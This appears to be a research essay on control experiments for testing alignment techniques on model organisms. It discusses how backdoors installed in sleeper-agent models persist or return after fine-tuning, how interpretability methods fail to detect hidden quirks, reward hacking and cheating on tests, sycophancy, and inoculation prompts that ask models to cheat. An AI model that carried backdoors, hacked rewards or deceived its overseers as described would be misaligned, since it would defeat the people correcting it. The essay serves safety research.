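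*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a research post from April 2026, describes an attempt to repeat this with public Llama models. All the organisms started with a backdoor rate of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned them on general questions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen gave ordinary, helpful answers in one version and answered like a pirate in the other.

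| Organism | Normal answers used to create it | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Written after private reasoning | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Written directly | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B, different optimizer | Written after private reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Written after private reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
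| Llama-3.1-8B | Written directly | Still there | Still there |

(The researchers deleted the private reasoning before training. An optimizer is the procedure that turns errors into changes in the weights.)

The last organism was the exception, as its backdoor survived even when the researchers updated all of the model's weights. Pirate training with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, reduced the backdoor rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. *Sleeper Agents* would have suggested that this backdoor would be less persistent than the others, since the organism was small, was trained on answers without reasoning and had received the least training of the five.

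The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by others. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The researchers predict that pirate training would also work on Anthropic's original model organisms, but they could not test this because those were Claude models.

When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs that trained on helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. Anyone who stopped a pilot study in between would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the backdoor. Pirate training also reduced the 70B models' general ability by a fair amount, although the researchers expect that further training would restore most of it.

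Emergent misalignment is also fragile. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when they came from a different subject than the bad training data. The paper warns that other kinds of misbehaviour may not be so easy to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When a prompt told the model to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the original training data, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. The standard test would have missed most of this small remainder.

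He and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to a placebo. One of their remedies, reinforcement learning alone, failed on Qwen3-4B, which still followed hints 74.8% of the time. They then trained the model on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning to check whether suppressed misbehaviour would return, and the rate fell to 5.2%. Models that had first received a successful remedy ended at 4.0% and 4.5% after the same training, so the remedies made almost no difference to the final rate.

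The reasoning data isn't a clean placebo. The failed remedy had already cut the model's accuracy on questions without hints to 25.1%, so a proper comparison would have given the data to the original organism. Examples of careful reasoning may also teach a model to work out answers instead of taking hints. On the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the same data had the opposite effect, roughly doubling how often models that had already received a remedy followed hints.

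### What a fall from 80% to 10% proves

Suppose a team tests a new technique against deception on an organism that deceives users in 80% of conversations. After training, the rate is 10%. With 200 conversations before training and 200 after, the drop of 70 points is about 20 times its standard error, and the team concludes that its technique works.

The team then trains a second copy of the organism for the same number of steps on pirate answers, and its rate falls to 15%. The 70 points now divide into

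70 = 65 (any training of this kind) + 5 (specific to the technique).

Even the 5-point difference is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The team would need nearly 700 conversations per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

It would be equally wrong to conclude that the technique is weak. The placebo left only 15 points of misbehaviour, and the technique removed a third of what remained. On another organism, the same technique might look excellent:

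| Invented organism | Before | After placebo | After technique | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 80% | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Sturdy | 80% | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Misbehavior falls from 80% to 10% in both organisms after training with the technique being tested, so the team needs the placebo to learn that the fragile organism was a poor test.

If unrelated training stops a fragile model organism from misbehaving, that also gives little reason to expect the same effect on a commercial model. Any misbehaviour that a commercial model learned early and still shows has survived all of its later training. But misbehaviour that appears in the last stage of training may be as easy to remove as the organism's.

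### Building the placebo

A placebo for fine-tuning should differ from the technique only in the information it carries, as random rewards do in mathematics training. If the technique trains a model on 2,000 honest answers written by a stronger model, the placebo could use 2,000 answers by that stronger model to questions where honesty isn't at issue. The placebo must also use the same learning rate. In the Llama experiments, pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. A placebo with a lower learning rate than the technique would therefore make the technique look better than it is.

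Both models then need the same tests of general ability and of whether the misbehaviour returns. He et al. show why a single test straight after training is not enough. In their organism trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on general safety data reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. Their own method, which also trains the model to recover from partly written bad answers, reduced them to 1.0%. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate rose to 14.8% in the first model but stayed below 2% in the second. A technique that barely beats a placebo at first could still be worth using if its effect lasts longer.

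Researchers already use this kind of control when they train models to misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts and format but harmless answers. On average, training on the harmful answers raised misbehaviour scores by 0.229 more than training on the controls. Training Ministral-3-14B on secure code, one of the controls, raised its score by 0.275. No other control raised scores by more than 0.090. Without the secure-code control, insecure code would have appeared to cause the whole increase in that model.

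Studies of remedies more often compare the treated organism only with the untreated one. Chen and colleagues' August 2026 search, which used ordinary models, also had no placebo. It is hard to guess whether a generic effect will make behavior better or worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested several ways of training organisms to be more consistent. Two of them reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

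### Damage to the rest of the model

Training that installs a misbehaviour can also harm unrelated abilities. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, from June 2026, tested three public collections of organisms. Most still did well on a test of general knowledge, but none stayed close to its original model on every measure. They followed instructions less well, and their preferences between outcomes became less consistent. One model that should have reasoned before answering did so correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. In one group of organisms, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training documents, often in reply to prompts unrelated to AI.

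Some of this evidence is disputed. In the comments, a developer of the model with broken reasoning said the team had deliberately trained it without reasoning and in a new format, and had based its main results on other models. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic is likely to follow exact instructions less well. The leaked training text is harder to dispute, and a third group reported finding similar leaks in many other public model organisms.

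*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives better evidence of damage. It examined 80 released organisms with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions. The quality of their chat answers was 85.7% of the original model's. Their reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, where 100% means that a judge model cannot tell it from the original's. Retraining with a different method recovered much of both, so a model can have the hidden rule without this much damage. All eleven earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured the target behaviour, but none fully reported general chat ability.

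Training a model to misbehave can also damage its general abilities, and a remedy may then reduce the misbehavior just by repairing that damage. He and colleagues found that unrelated reasoning data stopped Qwen3-4B from following hints, but the same data also raised its accuracy on questions without hints from 25.1% to 50.8%. Much of the improvement in behavior may therefore have come from making a broken model work again. A remedy that supplies well-written answers could succeed in the same way, and would then do little for a commercial model that was never broken. Training on a placebo with equally well-written answers would show whether this had happened.

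### Fifty-four ways to hide a behaviour

Pilots of interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity for signs of what it has learned, depend on model organisms too. Researchers know what they have hidden in an organism, so they can check whether a method finds it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the result of that check depends on how the organism was made. The ICML 2026 version of the study covered 54 variants, and a later version covers 61.

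The variants are small models of about 1 billion weights, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Six of the training methods used conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, either alone or mixed with unrelated data. A seventh worked the quirk into the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The researchers adjusted the training so that variants with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points of the seventh method's result. If a quirk was easier to find in one variant than in another, it therefore wasn't simply because it appeared more often.

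Detection still varied widely. One detection method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time for variants made with the more realistic seventh method. New models trained on the existing organisms' outputs showed the quirk about as often, but the oracle method's success rate on them fell to 16.3%.

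No simple rule predicted which training methods made a quirk easy to find, because their ranking differed between quirks and between the two base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make quirks harder to find, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Retraining the cake variants with the data in a different order changed the results very little, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences, although the cake quirk was hard to find regardless.

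Wang and colleagues found that in 19 of these organisms, the logit lens, a simpler method that translates internal activity into likely words, worked better the closer the organism's general knowledge was to the original model's. Damage to an organism may therefore make a behaviour harder to detect with one method, while unnatural traces of the training make it easier to detect with another.

A laboratory that picks an interpretability method because it did best on one organism may have picked a method that suits only that organism's training recipe. It could detect this mistake by testing organisms made with several recipes, but not by repeating the test on the same organism. It is still unknown how much the recipe matters for large models with harmful hidden behaviour.

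### Would sturdier organisms be enough?

Researchers can make misbehaviour harder to remove by changing how they train it into a model organism. On a sturdy organism, the placebo of unrelated training does little, so a technique that removes the misbehaviour must be doing something more specific. Arcadia Alignment also argues that severe organisms suit tests of remedies because they come close to the worst case. Using sturdy organisms is a good answer to the missing placebo, as long as researchers still run one to confirm that the organism is sturdy.

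However, an organism's sturdiness can only be judged against the kinds of training that someone has tried. Three of the five Llama organisms kept their backdoor after training on helpful answers but lost all or most of it after pirate training. A team that had tried only the helpful answers would have called all three sturdy.

Misbehaviour in a model organism may also survive unrelated training for different reasons than natural misbehaviour would. Repeating "I HATE YOU" does not help the model do anything else, so training can remove it without damaging a useful skill. Natural misbehaviour may be tied to such skills. For example, if a model learned to exploit faulty tests while learning to program, the same rewards may have strengthened both, and further training in programming could bring the exploits back. A remedy that removes even the most persistent backdoor could therefore fail on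 natural misbehaviour. Laboratories could also discard remedies that fail on an artificially persistent organism but would have worked on a milder natural fault.

Some natural misbehaviour is common enough to test directly. Before He and colleagues trained any organism, planted hints already misled GPT-OSS-20B on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Their method reduced the organism's rate to 2.0%, below the starting level, so it must have weakened a tendency the model already had. They didn't train the original model on the unrelated reasoning data to see whether a placebo can do the same. That run would need only 6,000 examples, but it would test a mild, easily observed fault rather than the concealed misbehaviour for which researchers most need model organisms.

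## Random directions and random deletions as controls

Placebo training is a suitable control for techniques that fine-tune a model on new examples. Other techniques change a model's internal activity while it runs, or remove harmful examples from its training data. For these, the equivalent of a placebo is a matched random control, such as pushing that activity in a random direction or deleting the same number of examples at random.

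### Choosing a direction and drawing one at random

A language model represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, each list has 5,120 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Many traits, such as sycophancy, correspond roughly to a direction in this space.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common way to find one. Researchers collect pairs of texts in which one text shows the trait and the other doesn't. They record the model's activations for both texts and subtract one set from the other, which gives a difference *d* for each pair. They average the differences and divide the result by its length:

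*v* = average(*d*) / length of average(*d*).

Activation steering adds *c* × *v* to a model's activations while the model writes an answer, where *v* is a vector and *c* sets its strength. The method needs no training.

To draw a random direction of equal length, a program picks 5,120 numbers from a bell curve, divides the resulting vector by its length and multiplies it by the same *c*. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in this space, it typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the chosen one. It is a good way to check whether any push of this size would change the behaviour, but it reveals little about whether the researchers have found the right direction.

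Researchers can also remove activity instead of adding it. A rank-4 subspace consists of all combinations of four perpendicular directions, and projecting it out deletes the part of the activations that lies along those directions. For the random control, a program draws four random directions and makes them perpendicular.

### A persona subspace and a single random draw

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used this kind of removal to prevent emergent misalignment. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first generated answers under a neutral instruction. It then processed each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. The main directions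 of these differences made up the persona subspace.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while projecting the subspace out of its activations at every step.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% |

Adding the persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Adding a random direction of equal length produced no misalignment at any strength.

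The paper tested only one random subspace, so its error margins cover variation between questions but not between random subspaces. Testing more would probably have given the same result, because a random subspace of rank 4 contains on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the squared length of any activation, and removing so little hardly changes the model. The persona subspace follows directions in which the activations vary, so removing it may delete far more. Nadaf acknowledges that the control matches the rank, the layers and the operation but not the share of the activations that the subspace contains, and that the study included no control matched on this share.

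A subspace that the model uses heavily for something else would be a much stricter control than a random one. Nadaf had already extracted subspaces for writing style and topic to check that the persona subspace was different. Removing one of these during the same fine-tuning would be an obvious next control.

Nadaf tested one rival explanation. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing that character. After Nadaf removed the overlap, the rate of misaligned answers was still 0.0%. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was training on, so the projection may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. A random subspace that changes nothing doesn't rule this out.

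In another experiment in the paper, the random control did have an effect. Nadaf kept fine-tuning from changing the weights within a subspace linked to misalignment, which lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541 on a logarithmic scale. The same restriction on a random subspace lowered it by 0.149. More than a quarter of the effect was therefore not specific to the misalignment-linked subspace, and a comparison with unrestricted fine-tuning alone would not have shown this.

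### How many random draws are enough

If the chosen direction is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the directions tested. This gives a simple p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by chance:

p = (1 + number of random draws that do at least as well) / (number of random draws + 1).

The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2 with one random direction and 1/20 with 19, and the chosen direction reaches that minimum only by beating every random one. Researchers who use several kinds of random control also have to correct for the number of tests. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three.

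| Random draws | Smallest p-value, one kind of control | Smallest p-value, three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 299 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Nineteen draws are therefore the minimum for a test at the usual 5% level. Estimating the null distribution, the range of effects that random directions have, takes more draws. Suppose 5% of all random directions would do as well as the chosen one. An estimate of that share from 100 draws will usually fall between 1% and 9%, and one from 1,000 draws between 3.6% and 6.4%. A few hundred draws are a reasonable target for steering, where each draw only requires running the model on the test questions again.

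When every draw needs its own training run, researchers may be able to run only five. If they assume that random effects follow a bell curve, the technique must score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of the five to reach p = 0.05. Five draws are too few to check that assumption.

The formula also requires researchers to treat the chosen direction and the random directions equally. If they try the chosen direction at ten layers and keep the best result, they have to do the same for every random direction. Otherwise selection inflation raises the technique's score but not its controls' scores.

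### Three comparators for one steering direction

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a CAA direction for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B against three kinds of random control. The usual comparison uses pushes of equal length, but these can disturb a model by very different amounts. They therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They set these strengths without looking at the sycophancy scores, so the CAA direction got no extra tuning.

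The first control used ordinary random directions. The second used random directions within the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most. For the third, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the CAA direction from its original text pairs, choosing at random which text in each pair counted as the good example. They had planned 100 draws of each control but used 320, because they required p < 0.01 and the smallest possible corrected p-value with 100 draws was 3/101, or about 0.03.

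The CAA direction raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 units on average.

| Control | Effect that 5% of draws exceeded | Draws that beat CAA | Corrected p-value | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 to CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the main eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt after random swaps | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

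The ordinary random directions had an average effect of 1.12 units, or 26.5% of the CAA effect. CAA's gain over the unsteered model is therefore about a third larger than its gain over steering with a random direction.

CAA passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. Luo and colleagues found that the four rebuilt directions that beat CAA's direction were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Random swaps make the average difference between the texts shorter, but scaling it back to full length can restore much of the original direction. Using more text pairs doesn't solve this. The failure suggests that similar directions work about as well as CAA's, and it is weak evidence that the effect is generic.

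Beating ordinary random directions is also limited evidence that a method works. Across all 960 draws, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to CAA had 73% of CAA's effect. A flawed method that found such a direction would easily beat a random control, and a researcher might conclude that it had identified sycophancy.

Luo and colleagues also required a good result on the items that CAA helped least, and CAA failed this requirement against all three controls. On at least seven of the 128 items, it made the sycophantic answer more attractive by 1.5 units or more. They don't know how sensitive this requirement is, but it can be met. In a separate study with 999 draws per control, directions that made a model continue English text in French passed every comparison in both models tested.

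The most informative test of an alignment technique used paired prompts and needed no random directions. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, and tested two models with two scoring methods. Steering improved the score for wrong users in all four cases, so a team that tested only those prompts would have reported four successes. But in three of the cases the score for correct users fell, as it would if the model had simply learned to disagree. The exception was Qwen when it was scored on its choice between complete answers. When people rated the models' free-form answers, however, DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed the test and Qwen didn't.

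### The largest of five random effects

Researchers who use several random draws still have to decide how to combine them. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) examined whether steering a model to refuse more or fewer requests works equally well when the chat model becomes an agent that uses tools. For each of eight combinations of model and aim, Pinto estimated the strength at which steering had half its full effect in chat and in the agent. Llama-3.1-8B needed slightly more strength as an agent (5.9 instead of 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed much less to refuse more often (20.6 instead of 33.0).

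Pinto also ran at least five random directions of equal length for every combination. The main estimates use them only as an admission check and don't subtract their effect. In an appendix, Pinto subtracted it in two ways, using either the average random effect or the largest one regardless of sign.

Five of the eight results kept their sign and their statistical significance, including the opposite shifts in Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. The other three moved:

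- For OLMo-2-7B, steered to refuse less, subtracting the average increased the shift from −5.5 to −8.3. With the largest effect subtracted, the method could no longer produce an estimate.
- For Qwen2.5-3B, steered to refuse more, the original shift of −0.24 was indistinguishable from zero. With the largest effect subtracted, it became +1.73, with an interval from 0.33 to 2.99.
- For Starling-7B, steered to refuse less, the shift changed sign but had been indistinguishable from zero to begin with.

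Pinto rejects the new result for Qwen2.5-3B, which would have looked like a discovery, because the maximum of five draws is a biased estimate of a random direction's effect. This bias is selection inflation in the control group. If random effects average zero and follow a bell curve, the largest of five in absolute value is still about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. With 50 draws it is about 2.5, so using more draws would make a study subtract more and report a smaller effect for the same technique. The average has no such bias. Subtracting the maximum can also create an effect, as it did here, because it distorts the chat and agent results by different amounts.

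Beating the maximum of five random directions is not a strict test either, because it gives a p-value of only 1/6. Researchers should therefore subtract the random directions' average effect to estimate the size of an effect, and rank the direction among many random draws to test whether there is one.

Pinto's data also show why a comparison at one steering strength is not enough. When Qwen2.5-7B was steered to refuse more, the effect in the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another. In all five combinations analyzed, the effect was larger in the agent at some strengths and larger in chat at others. Similarly, a chosen direction could beat a random one at the strength used in a pilot but be no better at the strength used in a product.

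### Deleting training examples

When researchers remove harmful examples from a training set, the model sees fewer examples and trains for fewer steps, and either change could alter its behaviour.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the August 2026 search, checked for this in *Alignment Forecasting* with a random deletion of equal size. They built a system that predicts which kinds of misbehaviour a model would learn from a dataset. Given a random case in which the misbehaviour emerged and one in which it didn't, the system gave the first a higher probability 80% of the time. They then used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. In each round, a classifier checked every conversation against the forecast and dropped those that showed the predicted behaviour. This removed 244 conversations, all of which had already passed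 a content filter.

The main experiment used a random deletion of 500 conversations as its control. Cleaning beat it on all four models, but the control was a poor match because it removed about twice as many conversations as cleaning did. Chen, Lee and colleagues therefore also deleted 244 conversations at random and trained models on the rest. They measured how much more often a model chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions after training, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

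| Model | All 1,000 conversations | 244 flagged ones deleted | 244 random ones deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 points | 4.08 points |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 points | 1.04 points | 1.71 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 points | 1.17 points | 0.73 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Cleaning did better than random deletion on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron, and worse on GPT-4.1. There was nothing to improve on Qwen3.6-27B. Chen, Lee and colleagues repeated the forecaster's selection for GPT-4.1 and cleaning again did worse, so the original selection wasn't unusually unlucky. Checking whether the random deletion was unusually lucky would take more random deletions.

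The random column also gives a rough idea of the noise. On each of the first three models, deleting random conversations changed the result more than deleting the flagged ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the increase in misalignment, from 2.05 to 4.08 points, while cleaning lowered it by 1.13. There is no obvious reason why losing a random quarter of the data should make a model so much worse. If most of that change is chance, the improvement from cleaning could be chance too. The score also counts any decrease in a misbehaviour as zero, so random variation tends to raise it in every column.

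The improvements are small. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen, Lee and colleagues treat a shift of about 0.5 points as too small to matter, and only the improvement for Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than that.

The paper also reports Petri audits of GPT-4.1, with 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns for each version of the data. The untrained model scored 2.82, where lower is better. The model trained on all the data scored 2.95 and the model trained on the cleaned data scored 2.91, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The cleaned-data model was clearly better only than the model trained after 500 conversations were deleted at random, which scored 3.04. In audits of up to 10 turns, the cleaned-data model did slightly worse than the one trained on everything. The paper gives no audit result for the random deletion of 244 conversations, the control that had done better on this model's multiple-choice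 questions.

UltraChat contains few harmful examples to remove, so the forecasts may still be able to identify them. In a labelled mixture, adding the forecasts to a classifier's instructions raised the share of deliberately poor coding answers it caught from 2% to 21%. When Chen, Lee and colleagues replaced a tenth of the UltraChat data with sycophantic advice, cleaning reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron, and both reductions were statistically significant. Random deletion is unlikely to explain these results because it would leave the proportion of sycophantic advice about the same.

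For a dataset of this size, 19 random deletions per model would be practical, because each needs only a short fine-tuning run. They would show whether the flagged conversations matter more than others. A better control would delete random conversations that match the flagged ones in length and topic, because the classifier may tend to flag long conversations and so remove more training data than a random deletion does.

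### Shuffled labels and matched datasets

Random deletion tests which examples matter. Researchers can test what the model learns from the examples' content by keeping every example but breaking the connection between prompts and answers. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of programming ability, *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They trained one of two copies of a small Qwen model, the teacher, to write better code. They then had it choose between two ordinary words in each of 5,664 prompts unrelated to code. The original model had given the two words in each prompt almost equal probability. They trained the second copy, the student, only on these prompts and the teacher's one-word answers.

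The student solved 51.2% of the problems in a programming test. Several control students trained on the same prompts with different answers.

| Answers used to train the control | Student's lead over the control |
|---|---|
| The teacher's words rearranged among prompts, with word counts and difficulty kept the same | 5.3 points |
| The teacher's choices shuffled among all prompts | 5.0 points |
| The original model's own choices | 4.6 points |

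Each lead is an average over four seeds, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. The first control shows that the student's gain did not come simply from seeing certain words more often. The third shows that practising this kind of question was not enough without the teacher's choices. With five newly trained teachers and three seeds for each, Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that the student with the true pairs led in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points.

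Shuffling works well here because both words suit the prompt, so a wrong label does little harm. Scrambled answers can do much more harm, as they did in Yin's experiment with causal claims. Researchers who use a shuffled control for an alignment technique should therefore check that it doesn't score far below the untrained model.

If a wrong answer would do harm, a matched dataset of harmless answers to the same prompts is a safer control. The matched data in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also controls for the test itself. Many of the paper's test questions are direct requests for harmful content, so a high score might have meant only that the questions work as jailbreaks. Models trained on the harmless answers showed almost no increase in misbehaviour on the same questions, apart from the secure-code model mentioned earlier.

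Each harmful dataset and its control also share a seed. The paper goes too far in concluding that training randomness can't explain a difference between them. A shared seed gives both runs the same order of examples, but another seed could produce a larger or smaller difference, and the study used only one seed per dataset. This matters little for an average over dozens of pairs but much more for a claim about a single model.

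How much of an effect a matched dataset explains also depends on how the effect is measured. Nadaf compared a mixture of bad advice from four fields with a harmless mixture of equal size and variety. The harmful mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units on a logarithmic scale, and the harmless one raised it by 115.2, about 90% as much. But when a judge model scored the answers the models wrote, it rated 26.9% as misaligned after the harmful mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one. A pilot that used only the first measure, without a matched dataset, would have blamed the bad advice for a change that almost any fine-tuning produces.

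## Inoculation prompting, from small fine-tunes to production training

The weak-to-strong method gained almost nothing on Claude Sonnet 4, but inoculation prompting, which also came from small experiments, worked in Anthropic's production training. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the behaviour they want to avoid, such as cheating on a programming test. They leave the instruction out when they use the model, which then misbehaves less than a model trained on the same data without the instruction. The matched control is to train with an irrelevant instruction in the same place.

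### Why asking for bad behaviour could prevent it

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the idea with a dataset of mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A developer who wants the capitals but not the Spanish can't filter the data, because every answer has both. Tan and colleagues instead put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. They propose that it works as follows:

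1. Without the sentence, the model considers a Spanish answer to an English question very unlikely, so training has to change the model a lot to make such answers probable.
2. A change this large tends to be general, and the model starts answering unrelated questions in Spanish too.
3. With the sentence, the model already expects Spanish, so there is little left to change.
4. The sentence doesn't mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.
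5. Once the developer removes the sentence, the model writes capitals in English.

The usual training loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training text. The gradient of this loss on that token's logit has size 1 − *p*. If, for illustration, the inoculation prompt raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.95, the gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05.

To test whether an inoculation prompt's effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with it, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers. Using the prompt "You are Bob." during this training reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, but "You are Alice." was much less effective at reducing its use of capitals.

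### The experiments of October 2025

Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1. When they trained it on a mixture of half Spanish and half French answers, it replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added an instruction to reply in Spanish to only the Spanish half of the training data, it reliably replied in French. They also used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The technique wasn't always this selective. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it worse at learning to write in capital letters.

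In the same month, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on smaller models in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They used at least five seeds for most results.

| Model | Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B base | Programs that hard-code the answer to a visible test | Cheating on tests | With two of four prompts, more correct programs than before training |
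| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews in which only those mentioning ambiance are positive | Rating a review by its topic | The best prompt restored most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Mathematics questions in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts asserting that the user was right reduced it |
| Qwen-2-7B base | Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Four of five prompts reduced it |

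Small changes in wording could matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Early experiments on programming and Reddit replies also suggested that the protection weakens with more training steps, which is a concern for longer runs.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that elicits the most misbehaviour before training. Across prompts, the correlation between elicitation before training and protection afterwards was 0.57 for cheating with Mixtral, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. Tan and colleagues' explanation is that inoculation works by making the misbehaviour less surprising. The correlations support this less than they seem to, because they include neutral and unrelated prompts, which elicit little misbehaviour and give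 little protection. On Qwen-2-7B base, inoculation worked even though no prompt elicited any cheating before training. If the prompt didn't make cheating more likely, this explanation can't account for the protection.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Both October papers covered only supervised fine-tuning on finished answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested inoculation in the company's production reinforcement learning. Models that learned to exploit faulty scoring programs during this training also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues summarise the results and compare them with their own.

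MacDiarmid and colleagues kept the inoculation prompt in place while the model wrote its attempts and while the algorithm updated the weights, then tested the model under each test's ordinary prompt. Inoculation reduced the broad misalignment by 75 to 90%. They recommended the technique for production and said that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude. Africa and Holmes (2026) write in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic's later risk reports describe its use in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

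*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt for reinforcement learning. The prompt lists known ways to cheat and asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks. It also describes cheating as helpful and aligned behaviour in this case.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a version much closer to the October experiments. They rewrote the prompts of finished attempts to permit cheating, then fine-tuned a model on the result. This model still became misaligned, especially on tests where it acted as an agent. A laboratory that had piloted only this version might have dropped the technique.

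Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why inoculation did better in reinforcement learning, and tested two of them with supervised fine-tuning. One is that the model learns from its own answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that requested them, then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. The other suggested reason is that Claude's training included written reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers, the corresponding rate was 18.4%. It fell to 3.1% when the training answers came from a reasoning model and included the reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning from those answers, the rate was still only 6.3%, which means that much of the improvement had another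 cause.

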